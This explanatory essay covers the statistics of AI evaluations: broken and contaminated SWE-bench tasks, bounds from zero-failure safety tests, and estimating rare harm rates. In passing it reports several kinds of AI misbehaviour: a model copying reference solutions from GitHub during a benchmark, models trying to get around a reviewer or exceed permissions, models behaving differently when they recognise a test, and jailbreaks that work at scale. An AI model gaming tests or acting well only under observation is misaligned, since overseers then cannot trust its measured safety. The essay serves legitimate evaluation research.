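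The successor benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, had more errors. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. AI agents under human supervision found 200 broken tasks, and engineers found 249 in a separate review. Some of the broken tasks were too lenient, so the highest attainable score is not simply 70%.

### Scores above the supposed maximum

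In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported scores on SWE-bench Verified of 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5 and 95% for Claude Fable 5. The higher score is an average of 477.5 solved tasks out of 500. If nobody could pass a faulty task, both Epoch AI's estimate and OpenAI's would make it impossible:

| Estimate of faulty tasks | Attainable maximum if none can be passed | Faulty tasks that a score of 95.5% must include |
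|---|---|---|
| 25 (Epoch AI, low) | 95.0% | at least 2.5 |
| 50 (Epoch AI, high) | 90.0% | at least 27.5 |
| 82 (OpenAI) | 83.6% | at least 59.5 |

With the low estimate, the excess is half a point, which could be an error in the estimate. With OpenAI's count, Mythos 5 must have passed nearly three quarters of the flawed tasks. One explanation is that many flawed tasks are hard but not impossible to pass. OpenAI describes them as "extremely difficult or impossible", and a system may infer the function name that a test requires from the project's conventions. Another explanation is that the model had been exposed to the solutions.

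We can't determine from the scores how much each explanation contributed, which limits what we can conclude from a further gain. Mythos 5 scored 1.6 points higher than Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's previous best model, a difference of eight tasks. If those tasks were sound, the newer model eliminated a large share of the earlier model's real failures. If they were flawed, it may only have become better at anticipating hidden tests. A list of the eight tasks would do much to settle the question.

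### Contamination

A benchmark is contaminated when its items or answers are in a system's training data. SWE-bench is especially prone to this because its problems and their solutions come from popular open-source projects that model developers also train on.

Near the ceiling, memorising a few answers can halve a system's failures. To gain ten points, a system that scores 50% on 500 items would have to memorise the answers to 50 items it fails, which would probably take widespread exposure to the benchmark. A system at 98% has only ten failures left, and memorising the answers to five of them takes it to 99%. Memorising a random half of the benchmark would also halve its failures, on average, without any change in its ability.

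OpenAI looked for contamination by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each SWE-bench Verified task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem description, for some tasks. Given one line from a description, GPT-5.2-Chat wrote out the exact fix. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model recalled in its written reasoning which version of the software had introduced a parameter that the tests required but the description did not.

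OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark. The probe is strong evidence of that exposure, but it did not measure how many points the exposure added to each model's score. If all 31 of those successes came from memory, they would account for 6.2 points of GPT-5.2's score. The probe also predates Mythos 5, and Anthropic says it screens its results for memorisation.

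A system with internet access can get the same advantage during the test by looking up the answer. While repairing SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied the reference solution word for word from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. They also describe a separate repair project that blocked such leaks and compared one model's results task by task. In that comparison, 186 passes became failures and 15 failures became passes, a difference that chance could not plausibly explain.

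Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. The reviews took 23 engineers a total of 404 hours. Many of the repairs only changed grading files, so not all of those 480 tasks were broken. The most common fault in the instructions was a missing requirement that the tests enforced. After each such repair, a second engineer who had not seen the original task or its solution wrote a patch from the new instructions alone, and the repair was kept only if that patch passed.

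The reference solution passes every time on the 642 tasks that remain, so a score of 100% is possible. Claude Opus 5's four failures on them are probably better evidence about the model than its 20 or so failures on SWE-bench Verified, because nobody has published how many of those failed tasks a correct patch could pass.

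## What does a result of zero failures show?

A system that passes every trial has an observed failure rate of zero. Its true failure rate may also be zero, or it may be too low to have produced a failure in that many trials. Testers can calculate how high the true rate could plausibly be, and the answer depends mainly on how many trials they ran.

### The rule of three

Suppose that every trial fails with the same probability p, and that the trials are independent, so a failure in one makes a failure in another no more or less likely. A single trial passes with probability 1 − p, and n trials in a row all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence bound is the failure rate at which that probability equals 5%:

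(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented this rule of three to doctors in their 1983 paper *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* For 300 trials without a failure, the bound is about 1%. A system that fails 1% of the time would get through 300 trials without a failure about one time in twenty. The approximation is close even for short tests. With 20 trials, it gives 15%, and the exact bound is 14%.

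Each extra nine of reliability takes ten times as many trials without a failure. A tester needs about 300 such trials to support a claim of 99% reliability, 3,000 for 99.9% and 30,000 for 99.99%.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations. No patient in any of the series lost a limb or died because of a major injury to a blood vessel, but the upper bounds still ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations, depending on how many patients each series had. One group of surgeons had already called the keyhole technique the method of choice for removing an appendix. Eypasch and colleagues thought such statements premature or even irresponsible if they rested on a single study.

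Some researchers use the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval, which at the 95% level replaces the 3 with about 3.7 and so gives a slightly higher bound for the same data. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses it to bound the chance that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. The lower end of the interval is zero in either case, so a result of zero failures is always compatible with a system that never fails, but no number of failure-free trials can establish that it never will.

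### A fall from three failures to none

Suppose an old version of a model fails 3 of 1,000 trials and a new version fails none. The relative error reduction is 100%, but the upper bound on the new version's failure rate is 0.3%, the same as the old version's observed rate.

The two versions could easily be equally good. If both had a true failure rate of 0.15%, the old one would fail at least three times in 1,000 about 19% of the time, and the new one would have no failures about 22% of the time, so neither result would be surprising. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing small counts, gives about a one in four chance that two equally good versions would split three failures this unevenly. As with McNemar's test, when one version has no failures, the other must have at least six for the difference to reach the 5% significance level.

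GPT-6 Astra's two failure rates, for example, fell to zero from very different starting points. If we take its predecessor's rates as exact, a model that still exceeded its permission 48.2% of the time would have less than a 5% chance of passing five trials in a row. A model that still tried to get around its reviewer 0.29% of the time would often pass several hundred in a row, and it would take 1,032 trials to bring its chance of passing them all below 5%.

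When failures are rare, a single one can determine whether a difference is statistically significant. *PresenceBench* (2026), a study of how well models adapt to a user's state of mind, found six breaches of its minimum safety standard in 72 trials under one set of instructions and one breach in 72 without them. Fisher's test gave a p-value of 0.116, and the researchers treated the difference as a hypothesis for later work. If that one breach had not occurred, the p-value would have been 0.028, which is significant, at least before correcting for the study's other comparisons.

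### From a bound to an estimate

An upper bound is deliberately pessimistic, so it can mislead when used as an estimate. Suppose that model A has no failures in 300 trials and model B has two. Comparing the upper bound for A (1%) with the observed rate for B (0.67%) makes A look worse, even though it failed less often. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns about mixing bounds and observed rates in this way, and about adding bounds together. If a model passes 300 trials for each of ten kinds of failure, the ten bounds add up to 10%. But if its ten failure rates added up to more than about 1%, it would have less than a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 trials, so adding the bounds overstates the upper bound on the total about tenfold.

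Bayesian methods give an estimate as well as a bound, but they need a prior, which is a statement of what the analyst believed before the trials. A convenient kind of prior works like an imaginary record of a failures in m earlier trials. After k failures in n real trials, the estimated failure rate is

(a + k) / (m + n)

When k is large, the imaginary failures hardly matter. When k is zero, the whole numerator comes from the prior.

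Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, work through an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. An old dye for medical scans causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and none of the first 167 patients given a new dye has reacted. The estimated risk of the new dye depends heavily on the prior:

| Prior | Imaginary record | Estimated risk | 95% upper bound |
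|---|---|---|---|
| All rates equally likely | 1 reaction in 2 patients | 0.59% | 1.8% |
| Jeffreys prior, another common default | 0.5 in 1 | 0.30% | 1.1% |
| Averages 0.15%, held loosely | 0.042 in 28 | 0.022% | 0.11% |
| Averages 0.15%, held firmly | 7.5 in 5,000 | 0.15% | 0.24% |

Statisticians regard the top two priors as neutral, but one gives an estimate twice as large as the other. Winkler and colleagues also consider such priors unrealistic here, because they make a reaction rate above 50% no less likely than one below it. They recommend a prior based on real knowledge, such as the record of the old dye. That seems sensible, but the estimate still depends heavily on judgement. The priors in the bottom two rows both average 0.15%, yet their estimates differ almost sevenfold because one analyst was more certain than the other.

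Smith, Winkler and Fryback became interested in this problem because of a real case, which they describe in *The First Positive* (2000). A new test screened newborns for a genetic disorder that affects perhaps one in 250,000. The first 13,000 babies all tested negative. Then Smith's daughter Casey tested positive. The chance that she had the disorder depended on the test's false-positive rate, and nobody had yet seen a false positive. Under three plausible priors, that rate was 1 in 2,300, 1 in 14,000 or 1 in 30,000, and the chance that Casey had the disorder was about 0.9%, 5.3% or 10.7% respectively.

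The rule of three would have given 1.7%. Assuming the highest plausible false-positive rate makes a real illness look less likely in this case, so it is less cautious than it sounds. Casey turned out to be healthy. Smith and colleagues note that after 100 false positives in 1.3 million tests, the choice among reasonable priors would have made little difference.

### The likelihood ratio of a clean result

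Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much a safety test with no failures should change someone's mind, whatever they believed beforehand. (Red-teaming means trying to provoke a system into harmful behaviour.) Kaur compares the hypothesis that the model has an elevated harm rate p with the hypothesis that it has an acceptable rate rp, where r is a fraction. Kaur mostly uses r = 0.5 because safety reports claim a halving more often than any other improvement.

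A model with the elevated rate passes all n prompts with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and a model with the acceptable rate does so with probability (1 − rp)ⁿ. The likelihood ratio is one divided by the other:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]ⁿ

After a clean result, the new odds that the rate is elevated are the previous odds times this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so the result provides no evidence. Kaur also states the strength of the evidence in bits, where one bit halves or doubles the odds.

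AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model with an elevated failure rate of 1% would produce about five harmful responses per run on average, and none in only 0.5% of runs. A model with an acceptable rate of 0.5% would produce none in 7.4% of runs. A clean run is therefore about 14 times as likely at the acceptable rate, which amounts to 3.8 bits of evidence for that rate over the elevated one. If the elevated rate is 0.01% and the acceptable rate is 0.005%, the chances of a clean run are 94.9% and 97.4%, so a clean run barely distinguishes the two models.

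The table shows what someone should conclude if they initially thought the two hypotheses were equally likely. The last column applies if exactly one of the 520 responses was harmful.

| Elevated rate | Acceptable rate | Evidence from a clean result | Chance the rate is elevated, after a clean result | Same chance, after one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 3.8 bits | 7% | 13% |
| 0.5% | 0.25% | 1.9 bits | 21% | 35% |
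| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.38 bits | 44% | 61% |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 0.04 bits | 49% | 66% |

For 520 prompts with no failures, the rule of three puts the upper bound on the failure rate at about 0.57% in every row. That bound is useful if the concern is a harm rate of 1%, but it gives almost no help in deciding whether the rate is 0.01% or 0.005%.

### When one failure outweighs a clean result

At low harm rates a single failure is much stronger evidence than a clean result. To find where the balance changes, note that for small p the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio for a clean result is about −np(1 − r). One failure multiplies the ratio by roughly 1/r, because it is 1/r times as likely under the elevated rate. The two results are equally strong evidence when

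np(1 − r) = ln(1/r) − np(1 − r), so p = ln(1/r) / [2n(1 − r)]

With 520 prompts and r = 0.5, this crossing rate is about 0.13%. One failure should change our minds more than zero failures would below this rate, and less above it.

Kaur emphasises harm rates above the crossing rate of 0.13%, where a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure (1.4 times as strong at a harm rate of 1%). This is correct but less striking than it sounds. Above about 0.27%, twice the crossing rate, one failure in 520 is also evidence that the model is acceptable, because a model with the elevated rate should have failed more often. The clean result is then just stronger evidence for the same conclusion. The two results support opposite conclusions, with the clean one as the stronger evidence, only between 0.13% and 0.27%.

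One reproducible failure is nearly enough to establish that a model can produce a certain output, but a result of zero failures is very weak evidence that it can't, because a model that produces the output very rarely would probably pass too.

We can also turn the likelihood ratio around and ask how many clean prompts it takes to reduce the odds by a chosen factor. Kaur's answers, again with r = 0.5, are:

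| Elevated harm rate | To halve the odds | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Which column to use depends on how bad a mistake would be. If a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and starts from even odds that the model is unsafe, the regulator should want a hundredfold reduction in those odds before approving a release.

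Kaur takes 100,000 trials as the most that a tester could feasibly run. At that length, a clean result halves the odds only if the elevated rate is above

p = ln 2 / [100,000 × (1 − 0.5)] ≈ 0.0014%

or about one in 72,000. For rarer harms, Kaur argues, the field should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence, such as methods that estimate rates too low to observe directly. Kaur does not assert that any particular catastrophic harm is this rare, because nobody has good measurements of those rates.

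The figure of 0.0014% follows from the assumed number of trials and standard of evidence, not from any change in a model's behavior at that rate. A tester who could run a million trials would have a boundary ten times lower. Making the acceptable rate much stricter helps less, because even setting it to zero would only halve the boundary.

### Trials that are not independent

These calculations assume independent trials, but many benchmark prompts are variants of a few templates. In the extreme case, 520 prompts might be 52 versions of each of ten requests, and the model might treat all versions of a request alike. The test then has ten independent trials instead of 520, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 26% instead of 0.57%.

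Real benchmarks are usually somewhere in between. A common correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between results within it. With ten prompts per family and a correlation of only 0.1, 520 prompts give about as much information as 274 independent prompts. With 25 per family, the equivalent is about 153. Kaur calls this a rough guide and recommends modelling the correlation directly for a final figure.

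Sampling several responses to the same prompt causes a similar problem. Kaur recounts that Anthropic gave Claude 2 328 prompts, sampled five responses to each, and reported harmful responses in four cases. Each case is a prompt, so the harm rate is 4 in 328 prompts. The number of harmful responses among all 1,640 is not given, though it matters because users receive individual responses. For one of the four prompts, about half of the sampled responses went wrong.

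One response per prompt is a weak check for failures. For *The Instability of Safety* (2025), researchers collected 20 responses to each prompt from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, while varying the randomness. A single response drawn from the 20 disagreed with the majority verdict for about 7.5% of prompts. A model that shows no failures on one pass through a benchmark may therefore still fail some of the prompts fairly often.

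The risk of overcounting trials is even larger with human red-teamers. If an expert tries 100 approaches, adapting each to the model's last reply, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. Kaur's second trial would start again with a different person or random seed and no shared notes.

### What the grader counts

A harm rate of zero means the grader flagged nothing. Nazeri and colleagues allow the grader to be a list of forbidden words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. With a word list, a model could describe something dangerous without using any listed word and still have a harm rate of zero.

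If a grader records no failures in n trials but misses a share w of harmful outputs, the upper bound on the true failure rate rises from about 3/n to about 3 / [n(1 − w)]. With 300 trials, a grader that misses 20% of harmful outputs raises the bound from 1% to 1.25%, which is tolerable. A grader that misses 90% raises it to 10%. Correcting for this requires estimating w by testing the grader on outputs already known to be harmful.

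The scoring rule must also stay the same between versions. A stricter grader counts more borderline outputs as failures, so the same model has a higher measured harm rate. Kaur considers this a useful way to make a rare category of harm frequent enough to test. But if a developer switches to a more lenient grader for the new version, a fall from three failures to none may be due entirely to the change in grader.

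### Tests that do not resemble use

The upper bound applies only to the kinds of prompts and settings tested. Nazeri and colleagues gave one model the same prompt at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. They saw no harmful outputs at 0.7 and four at 1.0, so the result at 0.7 would have been a poor guide for anyone using the model at 1.0.

No statistical rule connects benchmark prompts to the requests that users send, either. If a model fails only on a kind of request that is common in use but missing from the benchmark, even a million benchmark trials without a failure would put no limit on its harm rate in use. Kaur compared the prompts in two benchmarks of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to each other as to the real queries, measured by shared vocabulary.

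This is weaker evidence against the benchmarks than it may seem. Most people never ask a chatbot for anything harmful, so a set of hostile prompts should look different from ordinary traffic, and a clean result on them may well overstate the danger in ordinary use. The more worrying comparison is with real attackers, who rephrase a refused request, translate it or present it as fiction. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks and so could not make that comparison.

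Models can also recognise tests and behave differently in them. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models at OpenAI in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. In the tests, the model met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task. All six behaved safely less often in the tests than in real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions having opposite effects.

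The tests were too pessimistic about those models, but tests could also be too optimistic, which would be a much bigger problem when interpreting a clean result. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will pass as reliably as a safe one, so the likelihood ratio between the two possibilities is 1 whether the test has 500 prompts or 500,000. A tester who thinks there is a 5% chance that a model is like this has no reason to lower that estimate after a longer test of the same kind.

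### Why clean results are still useful

Kaur accepts that safety benchmarks have problems like these but rejects some critics' conclusion that they are close to worthless. For common harms, the arithmetic supports Kaur. A model with a harm rate of 1% has less than a 5% chance of passing 299 independent prompts, and seven of the eight test collections that Kaur examined have at least that many prompts. If the prompts are varied and the grader is sound, zero failures on one of those seven is good evidence that the harm rate on such prompts is below 1%.

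A benchmark can have enough prompts to show that a new model's harm rate is low but far too few to show that it is lower than an earlier model's. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, a tester needs about 4,670 prompts for each model, and the longest collection Kaur examined has 2,100.

A tester who wants stronger evidence can lengthen the test or find a method that separates safe models from unsafe ones more sharply. Let q₁ be the chance that a method draws a harmful output from an unsafe model, and q₀ the chance that it draws one from an acceptable model. Each independent clean trial then gives

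evidence in bits = −log₂[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]

Suppose a model's failure rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%. Zero failures on 520 prompts then gives 0.38 bits of evidence for the lower rate, and zero failures on twice as many prompts gives 0.75 bits. If prompts that elicit failures more often raise the two possible rates to 1% and 0.5%, zero failures on 520 prompts gives 3.8 bits, about as much as a test ten times as long with the original prompts.

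Skilled red-teaming could be more informative still. In Kaur's invented example, a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against a new model, that failure provides 3.17 bits of evidence, as much as about 4,400 clean prompts would at the 0.1% and 0.05% failure rates. But a high success rate against unsafe models is not enough to make a method informative. If a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, its failure provides only 0.58 bits, and if it succeeds equally often against both, its failure provides none.

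Testers can measure q₁ by trying the method on a model they know is unsafe, as a laboratory runs a sample known to be positive. According to Kaur, AI developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect them. The other rate, q₀, is harder to measure because it requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptable. If testers know only an upper bound on q₀, using that bound gives a cautious estimate of the strength of the evidence.

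## How can failure rates too low to observe be estimated?

By the rule of three, a tester needs about three million independent trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in a million. That is 30 times the largest test Kaur considered feasible.

A system also has to be much better than the threshold to have a good chance of passing. A model with a true failure rate of one in two million has only a 22% chance of getting through three million trials without a failure. A model needs a rate of about one in 13 million to have an 80% chance.

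When responses are short, grading them may be harder than generating them. If 10,000 copies of a model each answer a prompt every ten seconds, they finish three million trials in 50 minutes. A person who checked one response a minute would need about 25 working years to grade them. An automatic grader is faster, but if it wrongly flagged one response in 100,000, it would add about 30 false failures to the count.

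### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Safety engineers met this problem long before language models existed. In 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered software that may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during ten hours of use, as an aircraft's controls might require. Such software runs for about ten billion hours, on average, before it fails. Testing several copies at once shortens the wait:

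| Copies under test | Average wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Supporting the claim at 95% confidence would take a failure-free run three times as long. Butler and Finelli thought that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies, because each needed its own expensive hardware.

They also examined whether engineers could extrapolate from the bugs they had already fixed. In one program, the failure rate was 98% of inputs after the first fix and 0.08% after the sixth. A straight line through the logarithms of these rates implied that each fix removed about three quarters of the remaining failures. At that pace, reaching the target of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ failures per input would take 23 fixes. Even if the trend held exactly, finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years, because each bug shows up about a quarter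 as often as the one before.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers of self-driving cars would need hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. By their calculation, given in *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, showing with 95% confidence that the death rate is at most 1.09 per 100 million miles takes 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. According to Fortune (2016), the most any developer had driven at the time was about 1.3 million miles. Showing that the cars cause 20% fewer deaths than human drivers would, by the usual formula, take more than ten billion miles.

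Less severe outcomes require far less driving because they are more common. Fortune's figures for the United States in 2013 are 2.29 million injuries and 32,028 deaths in about three trillion miles, or roughly 71 injuries for every death. Suppose that a driverless fleet covers 100 million miles with 38 injuries and no deaths:

| Outcome | Expected at the 2013 rate | Invented fleet | 95% interval for the fleet |
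|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries | 76 | 38 | 27 to 52 |
| Deaths | 1.1 | 0 | 0 to 3.7 |

This fleet clearly injures fewer people than human drivers do, even if the true interval is somewhat wider because one crash can injure several people. Its death rate could still be three times the human rate. The injury figures are evidence that it isn't, but only if driverless cars have roughly the same ratio of deaths to injuries as human drivers. Any estimate of a failure rate too low to observe needs a similar assumption.

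### Making failures common and correcting for it

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then choosing one at random according to those probabilities. A tester who can read the probabilities can multiply those of the tokens in a particular response to find how likely the model was to write it, even if the model would write it only once in a billion attempts.

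Importance sampling uses this information to estimate how often a model responds harmfully to a given prompt. The tester makes an altered version of the model that produces harmful responses much more often, samples from that version, and gives each harmful response a weight that corrects for the alteration. With k samples x₁ to xₖ, the formula is

estimated harm rate = (1/k) × the sum of h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

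Here h is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, p is the response's probability under the original model, and q is its probability under the altered one.

Suppose that a model can give only three responses to a prompt, a refusal and two harmful answers, A and B:

| Response | Original model (p) | Altered model (q) | Weight (p / q) | Expected count in 1,000 altered samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
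| Refusal | 99.99% | 40% | not needed | 400 |
| A | 0.008% | 40% | 0.0002 | 400 |
| B | 0.002% | 20% | 0.0001 | 200 |

The weights add up to 400 × 0.0002 + 200 × 0.0001 = 0.1. Dividing by 1,000 gives 0.0001, or 0.01%, which is the original model's true harm rate. The standard error is about 3% of the estimate. Plain sampling would need about 12.5 million responses to be as precise.

The estimate can be far off if the altered model rarely produces a kind of harm that the original produces more often. Suppose there is a third harmful answer, C, which the original gives 0.05% of the time and the altered model gives once in a million. The true harm rate is now 0.06%. In 999 tests out of 1,000, C never appears among the 1,000 samples, so the estimate stays near 0.01% and looks just as precise as before. In the remaining test, C appears with a weight of 500, and the estimate jumps to about 50%.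 The estimates average out to the true rate over many tests, but any single test gives one that is far too low or far too high.

In *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, the Alignment Research Center tried importance sampling on a simpler problem, in which the output is a single token. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) extended it to whole responses in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They reduce the risk of missing an answer like C by blending the altered model with the original, choosing the blend that should give the steadiest estimates. Blending ensures that every response the original could give remains possible, but some may still not appear in 1,000 samples.

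### How far down the estimates have been checked

Angell and colleagues tested the method on 313 harmful requests and five small open models. For each request, they drew 10,000 responses from the original model and measured the share that a grader judged harmful. Estimates from 1,000 altered samples generally agreed with this share. Across their experiments, importance sampling matched the brute-force results with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000.

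This check covers only moderately rare outputs. A response with a probability of one in 10,000 appears on average once in 10,000 samples, and the researchers excluded requests for which brute-force sampling found no harmful response. This exclusion also distorts the comparison for the rarest outputs. A request with a true harm rate of one in 100,000 is included only if it happens to produce a harmful response in those samples, and its brute-force rate is then at least ten times too high.

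Some published estimates are far below this range. The estimated harm rate for Microsoft's Phi-4 on one request was 5 × 10⁻¹², so a tester would have to draw about 200 billion responses, on average, to see one harmful example. The estimate may be right, but the evidence for it comes from checks on outputs millions of times more common.

When Llama 3.1 8B chose the most probable token at every step, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. In the brute-force run, which sampled 10,000 random responses to each request, it responded harmfully at least once to 74% of the requests. For Olmo 3 7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

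Grading errors may explain part of the increase, though. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, a request that never produced harm would still have a 63% chance of at least one flag across 10,000 responses. Importance sampling doesn't remove this problem, because wrongly flagged responses still add to the estimate. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that graders make mistakes. Their method also requires access to the model's internals, so outside testers can't use it on a closed model without the developer's help.

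### Adding up the probabilities of known harmful responses

Nazeri and colleagues avoid sampling error by calculating a lower bound on the failure rate directly. Their program explores a tree of possible responses in which each branch adds a token. It extends branches that are fairly probable and, judging by the model's internal activity, likely to become harmful. When the grader flags a branch, the program stops extending that branch and adds its probability to a running total.

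Suppose the program finds a harmful answer that depends on three unlikely tokens, with probabilities of 20%, 5% and 0.1%, and every other token is practically certain. The answer's probability is 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.001, or one in 100,000. If the program also finds a different harmful answer with a probability of two in a million, the harm rate must be at least 12 in a million. Finding more harmful answers can only raise this lower bound, so it remains valid even if a poor search leaves it well below the true rate.

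The bound assumes that the grader is right and that a response, once harmful, stays harmful however it continues. The experiments below used requests for the ingredients of an explosive, and the grader checked responses for three chemical names. A response that named one only to warn against it would count as harmful. The bound would then be mathematically correct but overstate the danger.

Each experiment had a budget of 1,000 tokens. The upper bounds come from ordinary sampling with the same budget:

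| Model | Temperature | Computed lower bound | Upper bound from sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.2 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.0 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.2% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 26.4% |

Ordinary sampling found no harmful responses in any of these cases, but the computed bounds prove that the true rates are above zero. The bounds are still far apart. For Llama at a temperature of 1.0, the harm rate could be anywhere from about one in 2.4 million to one in 19. The upper bounds are so high because 1,000 tokens were enough for only about a dozen to a hundred responses.

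Since ordinary sampling found nothing, it can't show how close the lower bounds are to the true rates. The search may also have missed more of the harmful responses at the lower temperature, so we can't conclude that Llama is a trillion times safer there.

A lower bound can show that a model is too dangerous, but not that it is safe enough. To calculate an upper bound of one in a million in the same way, the program would have to find harmless responses whose probabilities add up to 99.9999%. This is usually impractical because a model can word a harmless answer in so many ways.

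### From one prompt to a whole deployment

A harm rate measured on one prompt is a poor guide to the rate in deployment, because small changes in wording can change it greatly. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model under test. Phi-4's estimated harm rate on one request was about one in a million in the original wording and 19% in the worst rewording. Ordinary sampling also showed more harm after rewording. With 100 responses to each of 100 requests, Phi-4 responded harmfully at least once to 5% of the original requests and to 31% of the worst rewordings.

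The overall risk depends heavily on the most dangerous prompts users will send, which a small test probably won't include. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards) that fails thousands of times in testing but works after a million attempts in real use.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast these dangerous prompts using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows. They first estimate each test prompt's harm probability p, which can be useful even if the prompt has never produced a harmful response. They convert it to a score:

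score = −ln(−ln p)

Then they take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher than each one. If S is that share and the line is ln S = a × score + b, the score that one prompt in n exceeds is

score for one in n = −(ln n + b) / a

An invented example shows what the line implies. Suppose that one test prompt in 100 has a harm probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻³. The exponent has halved, from 6 to 3, and on a straight line it halves again with every further tenfold increase:

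| One prompt in | Has a harm probability of at least | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | test |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | test |
| 10,000 | 3.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 18% | forecast |

A test with one response to each of 1,000 prompts would very probably find no failures here, but the forecast is that a deployment with 100,000 prompts will probably include one that causes a failure about a fifth of the time. This level is typical for the riskiest prompt and is not a safe upper limit, because the riskiest of n prompts exceeds the one-in-n level about 63% of the time.

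### How accurate were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the risk of the riskiest prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Having fewer low forecasts is an advantage because they give developers false confidence.

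The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so these errors were small in percentage points.

To save computing, the researchers had mostly forecast the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which can be computed in a single pass through the model. They also ran a smaller, more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which they drew 100 to 500 responses to each of 10,000 prompts and counted every response that contained a key piece of information. The average error was only a factor of about 1.5. Angell and colleagues suggest that importance sampling could estimate such probabilities with less computation. A forecast based on those estimates would depend on the assumptions of both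 importance sampling and the forecasting method.

These tests support forecasts for deployments up to about 1,000 times larger than the test. Forecasting from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones extends the line by a factor of a million, and nobody has checked a forecast that large. Jones and colleagues also drew the test and deployment prompts from the same source, so their forecasts don't account for attackers who adapt when a model refuses.

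### Prompts of a kind the test never included

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, analysed where the forecast's errors come from. Even when the true curve is a straight line, fitting it to only ten points tends to make the forecast slightly too high, which is the safer direction. The forecast can also be too high when a score has a maximum, because the true curve bends as it approaches the maximum while the fitted line stays straight. They found signs of this in real chatbot conversations when they forecast the longest and most toxic messages.

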